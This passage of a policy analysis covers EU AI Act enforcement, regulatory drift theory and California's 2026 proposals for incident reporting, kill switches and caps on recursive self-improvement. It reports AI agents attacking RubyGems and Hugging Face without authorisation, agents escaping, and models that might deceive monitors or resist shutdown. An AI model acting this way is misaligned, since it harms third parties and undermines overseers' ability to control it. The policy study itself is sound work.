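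Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly and report only the worst cases. It may also not have known about the RubyGems attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, wrote that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the other two incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. Under EU law, a company that knows of a serious incident must report it, but one that never looks for incidents may have nothing to report. The EU would then have to rely on the duties to track incidents and reduce systemic risks, which are harder to enforce because they have no deadline.

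### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which treated the Act's two parts very differently.

| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses across the economy | A small number of developers |
| Original start | August 2026 for listed uses, August 2027 for products | August 2025 |
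| Start after the Omnibus | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Unchanged |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Commission can fine since | Not applicable to most systems | 2 August 2026 |

Listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The products include medical devices and toys. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU said the delay was because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

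The delay also weakens the protections rights advocates sought. A high-risk system already on sale before the new start date of December 2027 will be mostly exempt from the rules unless its maker significantly changes the design, so a company can avoid them by selling a hiring program in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Some public bodies and companies that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, but this duty also starts in December 2027.

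Some rights provisions fared better. Since August 2026, companies have had to disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Evidently, a visible harm with identifiable victims still attracted enough support for a new rule.

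### Enforcement so far

Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. But the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

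The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office contacted more companies about copyright and transparency than about catastrophic risk, partly because few companies train frontier models.

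On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

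Euronews called the Commission's inquiries an investigation in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but in November Virkkunen said investigations could follow the requests. By late November, no finding of a breach or fine against either company was public. The Commission was slower than California, which sued OpenAI that month, but it had held its powers for less than four months. It also appears to be preparing for long cases. Under draft rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

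Members of the public can do little to speed this up. The AI Office's complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can report anonymously. But rights groups have no formal right to complain if they suspect a developer of ignoring discrimination, nor do safety groups if they suspect it of hiding a model's escape.

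Several organisations and researchers have urged the EU's leaders to use the Commission's full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the AI Office to be able to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies say about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification would require more technical staff, since 36 people probably could not check every major developer's tests.

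### Whether the Act sheltered its model rules

The rest of the Act probably helped the model rules to pass. By late 2023 the EU had negotiated for more than two years over a law that rights advocates, businesses and many governments wanted settled. France, Germany and Italy could weaken the model rules, but rejecting them would have put the whole law at risk shortly before a European election. Separate proposals lacked this protection. The Commission eventually withdrew the AI Liability Directive, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it.

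But the model rules also had their own supporters. ChatGPT had alarmed the public, and European businesses that used other companies' models wanted the developers to bear some of the cost of compliance. Most of those developers were American, which made the rules easier for European politicians to support. A separate law on models might therefore have passed, though probably later and perhaps without binding duties.

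The model rules' survival in the Omnibus did not depend on the high-risk rules. The model rules applied to few companies, already had a Code and relied mainly on one central office, whereas the high-risk rules required new standards and authorities in 27 countries. These practical differences explain the outcome better than any preference for preventing catastrophe over protecting rights. They also suggest that a catastrophe provision that starts as the less popular part of a law can prove more durable than the rest if it is easier to administer.

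Putting the systemic-risk rules in the Act tied them awkwardly to product law, which is mostly written as if danger begins when a company sells something. The EU could fix this by defining a separate kind of incident for models, covering escapes, stolen weights and unauthorised attacks whether or not anyone is hurt. But this would mean reopening the Act, and companies would probably then ask for further delays elsewhere. Rights advocates, who have just seen their part of the law postponed, would have good reason to oppose that. Without new legislation, the Commission could partly address the problem by issuing guidance on Article 55 and stating in the Code that signatories must report such events even when they cause no harm. Neither step would bind a company that had refused to sign and was willing to fight in court.

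## How shared measures drift toward their largest constituency

An agency that enforces several kinds of rule has to choose what to work on first. The EU's AI Office, for example, sent its first questions about copyright and transparency to more companies than it sent its first questions about catastrophic risk. Even when a coalition passes a well-drafted law, one member can lose much of what it wanted if officials gradually shift their time to what the other members care about.

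### What counts as drift

A measure can drift toward the goals of its largest constituency even if nobody amends it. Suppose a state opens an office to receive reports of both deepfake fraud and escaped AI agents. After three years, its staff investigate every fraud report within a week but leave reports of escapes for months.

Dilution happens earlier than drift, while legislators are still negotiating. SB 53 lost most near misses this way, because the enacted definition excludes them however diligent the officials are. Under regulatory capture, officials might neglect both the frauds and the escapes to please the companies. People do move between government and industry. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. But an office can drift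 even if nobody in it sympathizes with the companies.

Drift is hardest to tell apart from a sensible change of priorities. If the office learned that escapes were almost always harmless, it would be right to move staff from escapes to fraud. A rough test is whether people who care about the neglected goal would accept the change after seeing the evidence for it.

### Effort moves to what can be measured

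The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some results much better than others. With two tasks, the worker's pay is

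pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed wage, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for them. The measurements contain errors, so part of the worker's pay depends on luck. A worker who dislikes risk has to receive extra pay to accept this. If the errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the extra pay is

½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where r is the strength of the dislike. If the typical error on the second task is five times as large, rewarding it equally costs 25 times as much in extra pay. The employer will therefore want to reward that task only weakly. But then the worker will neglect it, unless the employer also weakens the reward for the other task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may be a fixed wage that rewards neither.

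Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI office divides ten analysts between complaints about present harms and near misses that might warn of a catastrophe. With a analysts on complaints and b on near misses, the public benefit is 10√a + 20√b, so each extra analyst on a task adds less than the one before. Suppose also that the legislature sets the office's future budget by the benefits it can see, which are all of those from complaints but only a quarter of those from near misses. The office then maximises 10√a + 5√b.

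| Arrangement | Analysts on complaints | Analysts on near misses | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the public | 2 | 8 | 71 |
| Budget depends on visible results | 8 | 2 | 57 |
| Fixed budget, even split | 5 | 5 | 67 |

When the budget depends on visible results, the public loses a fifth of the total benefit and half the benefit from near misses. Using the near-miss loss as the drift in the earlier formula for the coalition's value would raise drift from 0.2 to 0.5 and lower V from 0.36 to about 0.23. A legislature that ignored results altogether would do better, provided the staff worked conscientiously without a reward.

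Success at preventing catastrophes is extremely hard to measure. Suppose an excellent office would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while a useless one would leave it unchanged. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 95 per cent with the excellent office and 90 per cent with the useless one. Someone who initially thought an office equally likely to be excellent or useless would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 51 per cent confident that it was excellent. But if an office halves fraud complaints from 2,000 a year to 1,000, everyone can see it within a year.

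Near misses are the best available substitute for data on catastrophes, because they are common enough to count. A narrow definition of "incident" that excludes them loses both the reports themselves and the figures that would let catastrophe work compete with other work for staff.

### Agencies with several goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this model to American government. He predicts that agencies will underperform on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with more measurable ones, even if their officials share Congress's goals exactly. Government rewards are cruder than a salesman's commission, but Congress can cut an agency's budget, narrow its powers or call its head to an unpleasant hearing.

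His main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and also protect wildlife and wilderness. Timber is easy to count, while rare animals are hard even to find. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly allowed logging in areas it had protected. Its staff's training and loyalties also favoured timber, so it was slow to develop better ways of measuring its other work. In 1964 Congress took away the service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

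Biber considers the objection that the agency may have been doing what Congress really wanted, since Congress had asked for higher timber sales while funding it. He replies that Congress has often disliked such results and tried to correct them. The objection still matters for AI, because a legislature may endorse catastrophe prevention in a law's preamble and then question officials only about chatbots.

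California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, is this kind of agency. It mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. A report about a model that deceived its monitors does not obviously resemble that work, and handling one badly will not hurt the office's reputation for responding to wildfires.

### Who notices when an office drifts

Political scientists have another explanation, which depends less on measurement. Officials may have their own goals and pursue them when politicians can't agree to stop them. This is bureaucratic drift, and McNollgast, in *The Political Economy of Law*, explains how much of it an agency can get away with. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.)

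Suppose a scale runs from 0, where an office works only on catastrophe, to 10, where it works only on present harms. The governor prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the Assembly 7, and they pass a law that sets the balance at 4. The officials who run the office would like 9. If they went that far, all three would prefer a lower number and could agree to amend the law. But if the officials stop at 7, three points from the agreed balance, the Assembly gets exactly what it wanted and can block any correction.

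Politicians also have to notice the change. McNollgast distinguishes "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for complaints. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because they take less time and let politicians win credit from the people they help. But a group will complain only if the harm to it outweighs the effort and expense of complaining, so politicians may not notice an agency's smaller changes.

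Catastrophic-risk advocates are badly placed to raise such an alarm. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot know what happened and whom to call, but no one can yet identify the victims of a future catastrophe. Advocacy groups can complain on their behalf, but under SB 53 they can't read the incident reports they would need to judge whether officials were neglecting a danger. Even an office that treated every complaint fairly would therefore spend most of its time on present harms.

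The politicians change too. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) describe an agency's structure and procedures as an advance agreement that limits later opportunism by legislators and the president. In a commentary in the same journal, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed to coalition drift, in which a later coalition has different aims from the one that passed the law. Protecting against drift by the agency can worsen coalition drift, since an agency that closely obeys today's politicians will probably obey their successors as well. California will soon face this problem, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027, when the state's duty to publish yearly summaries of SB 53 incidents begins.

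### Looking for drift in AI policy

Public databases of AI incidents are better evidence of who contributes to them than of what officials do. In a survey done before the state frontier laws, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found only two that collected incidents from the public. Wei and Heim later described three prominent databases, plus a monitor that searches news reports and is run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the top contributors to one of the databases, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society.

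Such contributors can find deepfakes or a $25.6 million scam, but they learn of an escape inside a laboratory only if someone publishes it. OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents it disclosed to California, so a database built from its public reports would have missed most of them. These databases therefore probably understate laboratory escapes compared with everyday harms, but this bias comes from how incidents are collected rather than from drift.

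Incident data are better in aviation than in AI. Researchers estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the regulator's reporting systems, so officials know roughly how many go unreported. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, which makes a similar estimate for AI very difficult.

Even a complete database would not prove drift, because common harms would fill most of it whether or not the office had drifted. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, of which 990 concern frauds that cost $10,000 each and ten concern escaped agents. If each escape had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the escapes would represent about 99 per cent of the expected harm, and an office that spent 99 per cent of its time on fraud would be neglecting them. If the chance were one in 100 million, the escapes would represent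 about 1 per cent, and the same division of time would be appropriate. People who disagree about that probability will disagree about whether the office has drifted.

Official testing moved in a different direction in 2025, when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Britain ethics advocates lost the most. Catastrophic-risk advocates may have gained, since they share security advocates' interest in weapons and hacking, but they may also face a subtler risk. In the multitask model, effort shifts toward work that is easier to measure. It is much easier to score whether an AI model broke into a network than whether it would deceive its developer, so even a security institute may favour the first kind of test. The British test of GPT-6 Astra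 is a good sign, because it measured attacks that nobody had asked the model to make.

Lawsuits have mostly concerned present harms. Of the states suing OpenAI, only California has sued over escaped agents. However, courts usually require an identifiable victim, and chatbots have harmed many more people than escaped agents have. The states also relied largely on general consumer and nuisance laws, so these cases can't show that a law about catastrophe has drifted. SB 53 is such a law, but it has been in force for less than a year, so it is too soon to tell whether it has drifted.

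A better test would follow one office over several years, recording how many staff handle each kind of report, how long investigations take, and how often they lead to a warning or an order. If investigations of escapes slowed while fraud investigations did not, and no new evidence suggested escapes were less dangerous, that would be good evidence of drift.

### When emergency management joined Homeland Security

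A well-known American example outside AI is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states with hurricanes, floods and other disasters. It was independent until 2003, when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. FEMA was still responsible for natural disasters, but the department was mainly concerned with terrorism. Emergency managers complained that FEMA was losing staff, influence and some of its preparedness work. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, FEMA's response was slow and disorganised.

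This looks like drift toward the department's largest constituency, but it moved attention from frequent disasters to a rarer, more frightening threat, the reverse of what catastrophic-risk advocates fear. The case therefore supports the claim that a small mission suffers inside an organisation built for a larger one, but not that common harms always take priority. After a shocking attack, the rare danger may have more political support.

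The comparison is weak in other ways too. Congress and the president had openly decided to put terrorism first, so part of the shift was deliberate. State and local governments also made serious mistakes during Katrina, and FEMA's leaders had little disaster experience. Finally, hurricanes come often enough to expose an unprepared agency within a few years, whereas an AI office that neglected loss of control of AI systems might look competent until an accident left nobody able to reform it.

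### Movement toward catastrophe

In 2026, attention to AI also shifted toward catastrophic risk. By the end of September, state attorneys general and Newsom had responded to the Hugging Face breach. Ziosi and her co-writers say that once-hypothetical risks from frontier AI are now serious and documented. They also expect California's early choices, such as how to triage incident reports, to shape how it handles these risks for years. If so, the breach came at a helpful time, while officials were still making those choices.

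Daily work on common harms can also help an office prepare for rare ones. Biber's prediction of neglect applies to goals that compete. When work on one goal makes another easier, an agency will do more of both. An investigator who traces stolen data after an ordinary AI incident practises skills that a loss of control would require, and learns whom to call at each developer. A unit that dealt only with catastrophes might go five years without a case, losing its best people to boredom and then its budget. The Office of Emergency Services may be a better home for incident reports than it first appears, since it already knows how to staff a crisis at night and give orders to several agencies at once. But those skills won't help it recognise a worrying test result, so it also needs technical staff. Hiring somebody who had studied how to carry out SB 53 was a good start.

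### What might prevent drift

An earmarked budget reserves money or staff for one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that restricting competing activities can substitute for rewarding a task whose results are hard to measure, and an earmark works this way. In the example above, reserving five of the ten analysts for near misses would raise the public benefit from 57 to 67 and recover about three-quarters of the loss. But a legislature can reserve only people's time, not their effort or talent. An office under pressure could relabel ordinary work as catastrophe work, or give the reserved jobs to its weakest staff.

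An AI office could go further by creating a separate unit for work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger rewards for the first. The office could judge its fraud team by cases closed, and give its near-miss team a steady budget and a yearly review by outside experts. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for a similar reason. Critics thought that promoting nuclear power made the commission a poor safety regulator, so Congress gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

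The effect of such a split is hard to measure. McNollgast notes that utilities ordered no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 1995, but gives much of the credit or blame to a different reform, an environmental law that let opponents raise safety questions during licensing. Slower growth in electricity demand and the Three Mile Island accident probably mattered as well, so the lack of orders is weak evidence of whether a separate safety agency did better work.

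Biber thinks splitting agencies has limited use because many tasks are too closely connected to separate. An AI agent that escapes and copies customers' data creates both a privacy case and a loss-of-control case, so two units would have to share evidence and agree on who leads. If the state appointed a coordinator, the coordinator would face the old conflict between goals. A small catastrophe unit would also have few political allies when budgets were tight. After Katrina, Congress compromised by leaving FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but limiting the department's power to take away FEMA's functions. Observers generally thought FEMA handled Hurricane Sandy in 2012 better than it had handled Katrina, though experienced leaders may explain the improvement just as well as the law does.

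A statutory reporting category is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The legislature could require SB 53's yearly summary to list losses of control and near misses separately, with the number investigated and the average delay. That would make some of the neglected work visible, which would both reveal drift and reduce its cause. The closest precedent in Biber's article is the National Environmental Policy Act, which since 1970 has made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects. By 2002, agencies were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber says the act profoundly changed how agencies make decisions, but the number of documents doesn't measure how much damage they prevented. Similarly, an AI office could fill in every category without learning anything from the exercise.

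Legislators can also give the weaker constituency a role in the agency's decisions. McNollgast calls this the "mirroring principle", because the agency's procedures then reflect the coalition that passed the law. For example, California could let a few outside experts on loss of control read the confidential incident reports, which advocacy groups can't see, and publish an opinion on whether officials were neglecting any of them.

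Some evidence suggests that politicians design agencies with drift in mind. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* found that agencies' structure, procedures and monitoring varied with measures of political conflict and electoral turnover, which fits the theory that coalitions try to make later changes difficult. But it doesn't show whether they succeed. None of these safeguards has a track record in AI policy, and the evidence from other fields is mostly theory and single cases. An earmark combined with a reporting category seems the best first choice, because the earmark keeps some staff on near misses even when nobody is asking about them, and the published figures make it harder to reassign those staff.

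## Whether modest laws build toward stronger ones or lock in weak rules

California may rewrite SB 53 before anyone can tell whether its enforcement has drifted. The law took effect in January 2026, and by December four legislators had drafted bills to strengthen the state's AI safety rules. This could mean a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass. But AI agents had broken into several organisations in the meantime, and legislators might have acted even without SB 53.

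### How a weak law could help

A modest law can leave behind staff, legal powers, data and routines that make a stronger law easier to pass and run. The best-developed research on this concerns climate policy. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and colleagues, 2015) observed that most places with a carbon price had first subsidised or required renewable energy. Economists usually prefer a carbon price because it cuts emissions more cheaply. But it hurts powerful companies immediately, while subsidies create solar and wind companies that later lobby for stricter rules on their competitors.

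*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw, Flachsland and colleagues, 2018) identifies four barriers that stop governments from adopting stricter climate rules: cost, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers. For example, Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power helped make panels cheaper, and California's air-pollution agency already had experienced staff when the state assigned it to regulate greenhouse gases.

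AI auditors are the closest equivalent to solar companies, since mandatory audits would bring them customers. But SB 53 requires no audits, and a duty to publish documents creates few businesses that would lobby for more regulation. The climate evidence is also limited, because places that care more about the climate are more likely to adopt both subsidies and carbon prices, so the order of adoption doesn't prove that one led to the other.

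### How it could get in the way

A weak rule is locked in when it persists because people copy it, invest in it or make it the legal ceiling. The standard theory comes from the political scientist Paul Pierson. His *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two-thirds. After a thousand draws, one more ball changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the early draws largely determine the result.

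Laws can behave similarly because people adapt to them. A developer trains its staff to meet a 15-day deadline, its lawyers learn what counts as an incident, and other states borrow the wording. Pierson thought politics was especially prone to this, partly because politicians have short time horizons and institutions are designed to be hard to change.

In the expert report behind SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues similarly warned that early design choices can have lasting effects, using the early internet as an example. They also warned that the opportunity to establish effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. These are reasons to act early, but also to worry about what the first law contains.

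The view that modest laws build toward stronger ones also relies on path dependence, since an agency with trained staff can be as hard to abolish as a bad legal definition. But it leads to different predictions than the view that modest laws lock in weak rules.

| | If modest laws are scaffolding | If modest laws lock in weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Accept wider rules, partly to bind rivals | Say the existing law is enough, or ask for a narrow fix |
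| Officials | Use the law's data and staff to propose more | Are busy running the law they have |
| Other states | Copy the law and add to it | Copy the law and drop stronger plans |
| Congress | Sets a national minimum | Sets a national maximum |

### OpenAI changes its position

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Besides the duty to monitor models in training and testing, OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

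The scaffolding account predicts that companies will ask for more regulation, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI's request is also compatible with lock-in. OpenAI had admitted a month before the request that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had an urgent reason to look responsible whether or not it had got used to SB 53. In April it had reportedly supported the Illinois liability shield. Its proposal was tailored to the Hugging Face attack, and a company that proposes a narrow fix early may be trying to head off a broader one.

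### The September order

Governor Newsom went further. On 18 September he gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four changes to the law. According to the State of California's text of the order, they were:

1. putting independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories;
2. having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
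3. requiring a "kill switch", which a verification organization would keep testing;
4. adding a range of loss-of-control events to the incidents that companies must report.

The second and fourth would strengthen duties in SB 53. The first three rely on the verification organizations in SB 813, which Newsom had signed nine days earlier. Officials could therefore build on existing legal terms and duties. They finished in 59 days, compared with almost nine months for the 2025 expert report, though alarm over the attacks probably explains much of the hurry.

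### What the November report proposes

The result was an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology.

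The report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says these would apply to all AI companies. But *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News), which summarises an Anadolu Agency story, says they would apply to major developers. Legislators will have to specify which companies the standards cover, because compliance costs that a frontier developer can easily afford could ruin a start-up.

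Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and keep assessing models during training, development and use. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, which Illinois's audit law doesn't require. The state could revoke the licence of an organization that lacked independence or expertise.

Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

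The emergency shutdown power has the most detailed procedure. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to work out with cloud providers how to stop a model's training, disable its agents and restrict access to it. Outside experts would regularly check that the model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. If something went wrong, the developer would have to contain it, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't.

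Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before issuing an order, UA.News reports. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

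This is a sensible design, but the report concedes that a model already running on independent servers elsewhere would be difficult to shut down. The power would therefore do little against a stolen model or one whose weights the developer had published. It also depends on officials being able to assess technical evidence within hours, and the Office of Emergency Services would need new staff to do that.

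The report's other catastrophe-specific proposal is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research, and the state could restrict that research if it posed a catastrophic risk. The disclosure is useful because officials can't enforce a cap on something nobody measures. But officials would have to decide what counts as automated AI research. If a human researcher uses an AI system to write half the code for an experiment, it isn't obvious how much of the experiment's computing should count.

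The report also recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, according to CalMatters. This public computing cluster gave unions and universities a reason to support SB 53, and it might give them a reason to support the new recommendations. They may need one because the report covers only catastrophic risk. Nearly all the supporters quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) come from groups concerned with AI safety or auditing. But the article draws on the governor's own press releases, so it doesn't show that rights groups were opposed or indifferent.

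### What the legislature has done since

By 2 December 2026 the legislature had passed none of this. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom had asked for action within 30 days and told reporters it would take five or six months longer under his successor.

Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but did not name them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and accept independent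 verification.

A new legislature takes office on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call a special session. Newsom plans another executive order so agencies can prepare for the bills before they pass. That might save some months of administrative work, but the shutdown power still needs a statute.

Becerra has promised to work quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He didn't mention the cap on recursive self-improvement. One sentence is weak evidence of what he will sign, but the cap also has the fewest natural supporters of any of the proposals.

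### The law or the incidents

SB 53's effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents because California had both. Other places and earlier dates give some idea of what might have happened with only one.

| | Before the Hugging Face breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier law to build on | California passes SB 1047, and Newsom vetoes it | Congress passes nothing, and companies sign a voluntary accord |
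| SB 53 as a model or a base | Illinois copies it and adds yearly audits | California drafts standards, a shutdown power and a research cap |

Illinois is the best evidence that modest laws lead to stronger ones. Its law copied California's but went further, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 7 July, before the breach. Congress is a poor comparison with California because President Trump opposes binding rules and Republicans controlled both houses. When Democrats asked for an emergency session in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

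California's work on outside verification also began before both SB 53 and the breach. SB 813 passed its first committee 10–0 in April 2025, according to the Senate analysis in GovBuddy. In June 2026, Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan agreed to coordinate his SB 813 with her auditor bill, AB 1405, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

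SB 53 contributed little to the evidence that alarmed people, because its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach. That evidence came from Hugging Face, independent researchers and the companies' own disclosures. According to California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026), Newsom said the breach made him act: "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this."

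The incidents therefore probably supplied most of the motive, while SB 53 and SB 813 made it easier to turn that motive into specific amendments. SB 1047 also helped somewhat, because its shutdown requirement and outside audits had been public for two years and officials didn't have to invent them. A failed bill can leave behind ideas and supporters, though no staff or legal powers.

### Whether California should have waited

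Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, still thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 makes the best case for starting with the weaker law. In it, Ziosi and her co-writers warn that governments that act too soon may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They think a law that makes companies disclose evidence helps with both problems, and they say further policy should follow SB 53.

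The Carnegie argument is a good one for gathering evidence, but SB 1047 would have gathered more of the evidence California needed, because its reporting rule covered dangerous autonomous behaviour even when it hurt nobody. The argument supports postponing the release ban much better than it supports replacing SB 1047's reporting rule with a narrower one.

Waiting also works only if warnings arrive before disasters. As far as is known, the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so California got a warning without a disaster. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that a visible near miss would come before any AI catastrophe, a state that always waited for one would be unprepared in the other 10 per cent of cases. It might also fail to respond to some near misses.

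Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compared commissioning a study after the veto to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They predicted that leaving liability out of the expert report would delay liability legislation until at least 2026. They were too pessimistic about safety rules in general, but liability has remained off the agenda. A modest first law can apparently help the measures it includes without helping others.

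### How weak rules spread

The best evidence for lock-in is New York, which dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases in amendments based on California's SB 53. Governor Hochul might have vetoed or weakened the ban anyway, but SB 53 gave her an alternative that companies already had to follow. Illinois shows that a state can also build on the same text. The sponsors of all three state laws have since called for coordinated pacing, so they, at least, think more is needed.

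The White House accord spread an even weaker set of rules, which companies can abandon without breaking any law. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord on 29 September 2026, 11 days after Newsom's order.

The accord could still be useful, because an outside auditor that has worked with a company under it for two years will know where to look if Congress later makes audits mandatory. But the administration can also cite the accord when someone asks for a law, and companies can say they are already doing what the president requested. It is too early to know which effect will be larger. The accord hasn't ended the push for mandatory rules in California, where Newsom's office has contrasted its proposals with Washington's voluntary approach.

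### When Congress sets the ceiling

The worst lock-in would come from federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws on a subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main spending bill, Government Technology reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force needs a judge to agree with it.

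A federal law could copy SB 53's modest duties and forbid states to require more. Something similar happened with junk email. In 2003 California banned most commercial email to people who had not asked for it. Before the ban took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state rules on such email and let companies send it until the recipient objected. The federal rule is still in force more than 20 years later.

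California fared better on car pollution. When Congress took over emission standards for new cars in 1967, it let California seek permission to set stricter ones, and it later allowed other states to adopt California's standards. This worked for decades, but a later Congress can weaken such an arrangement. In 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions, and the state sued.

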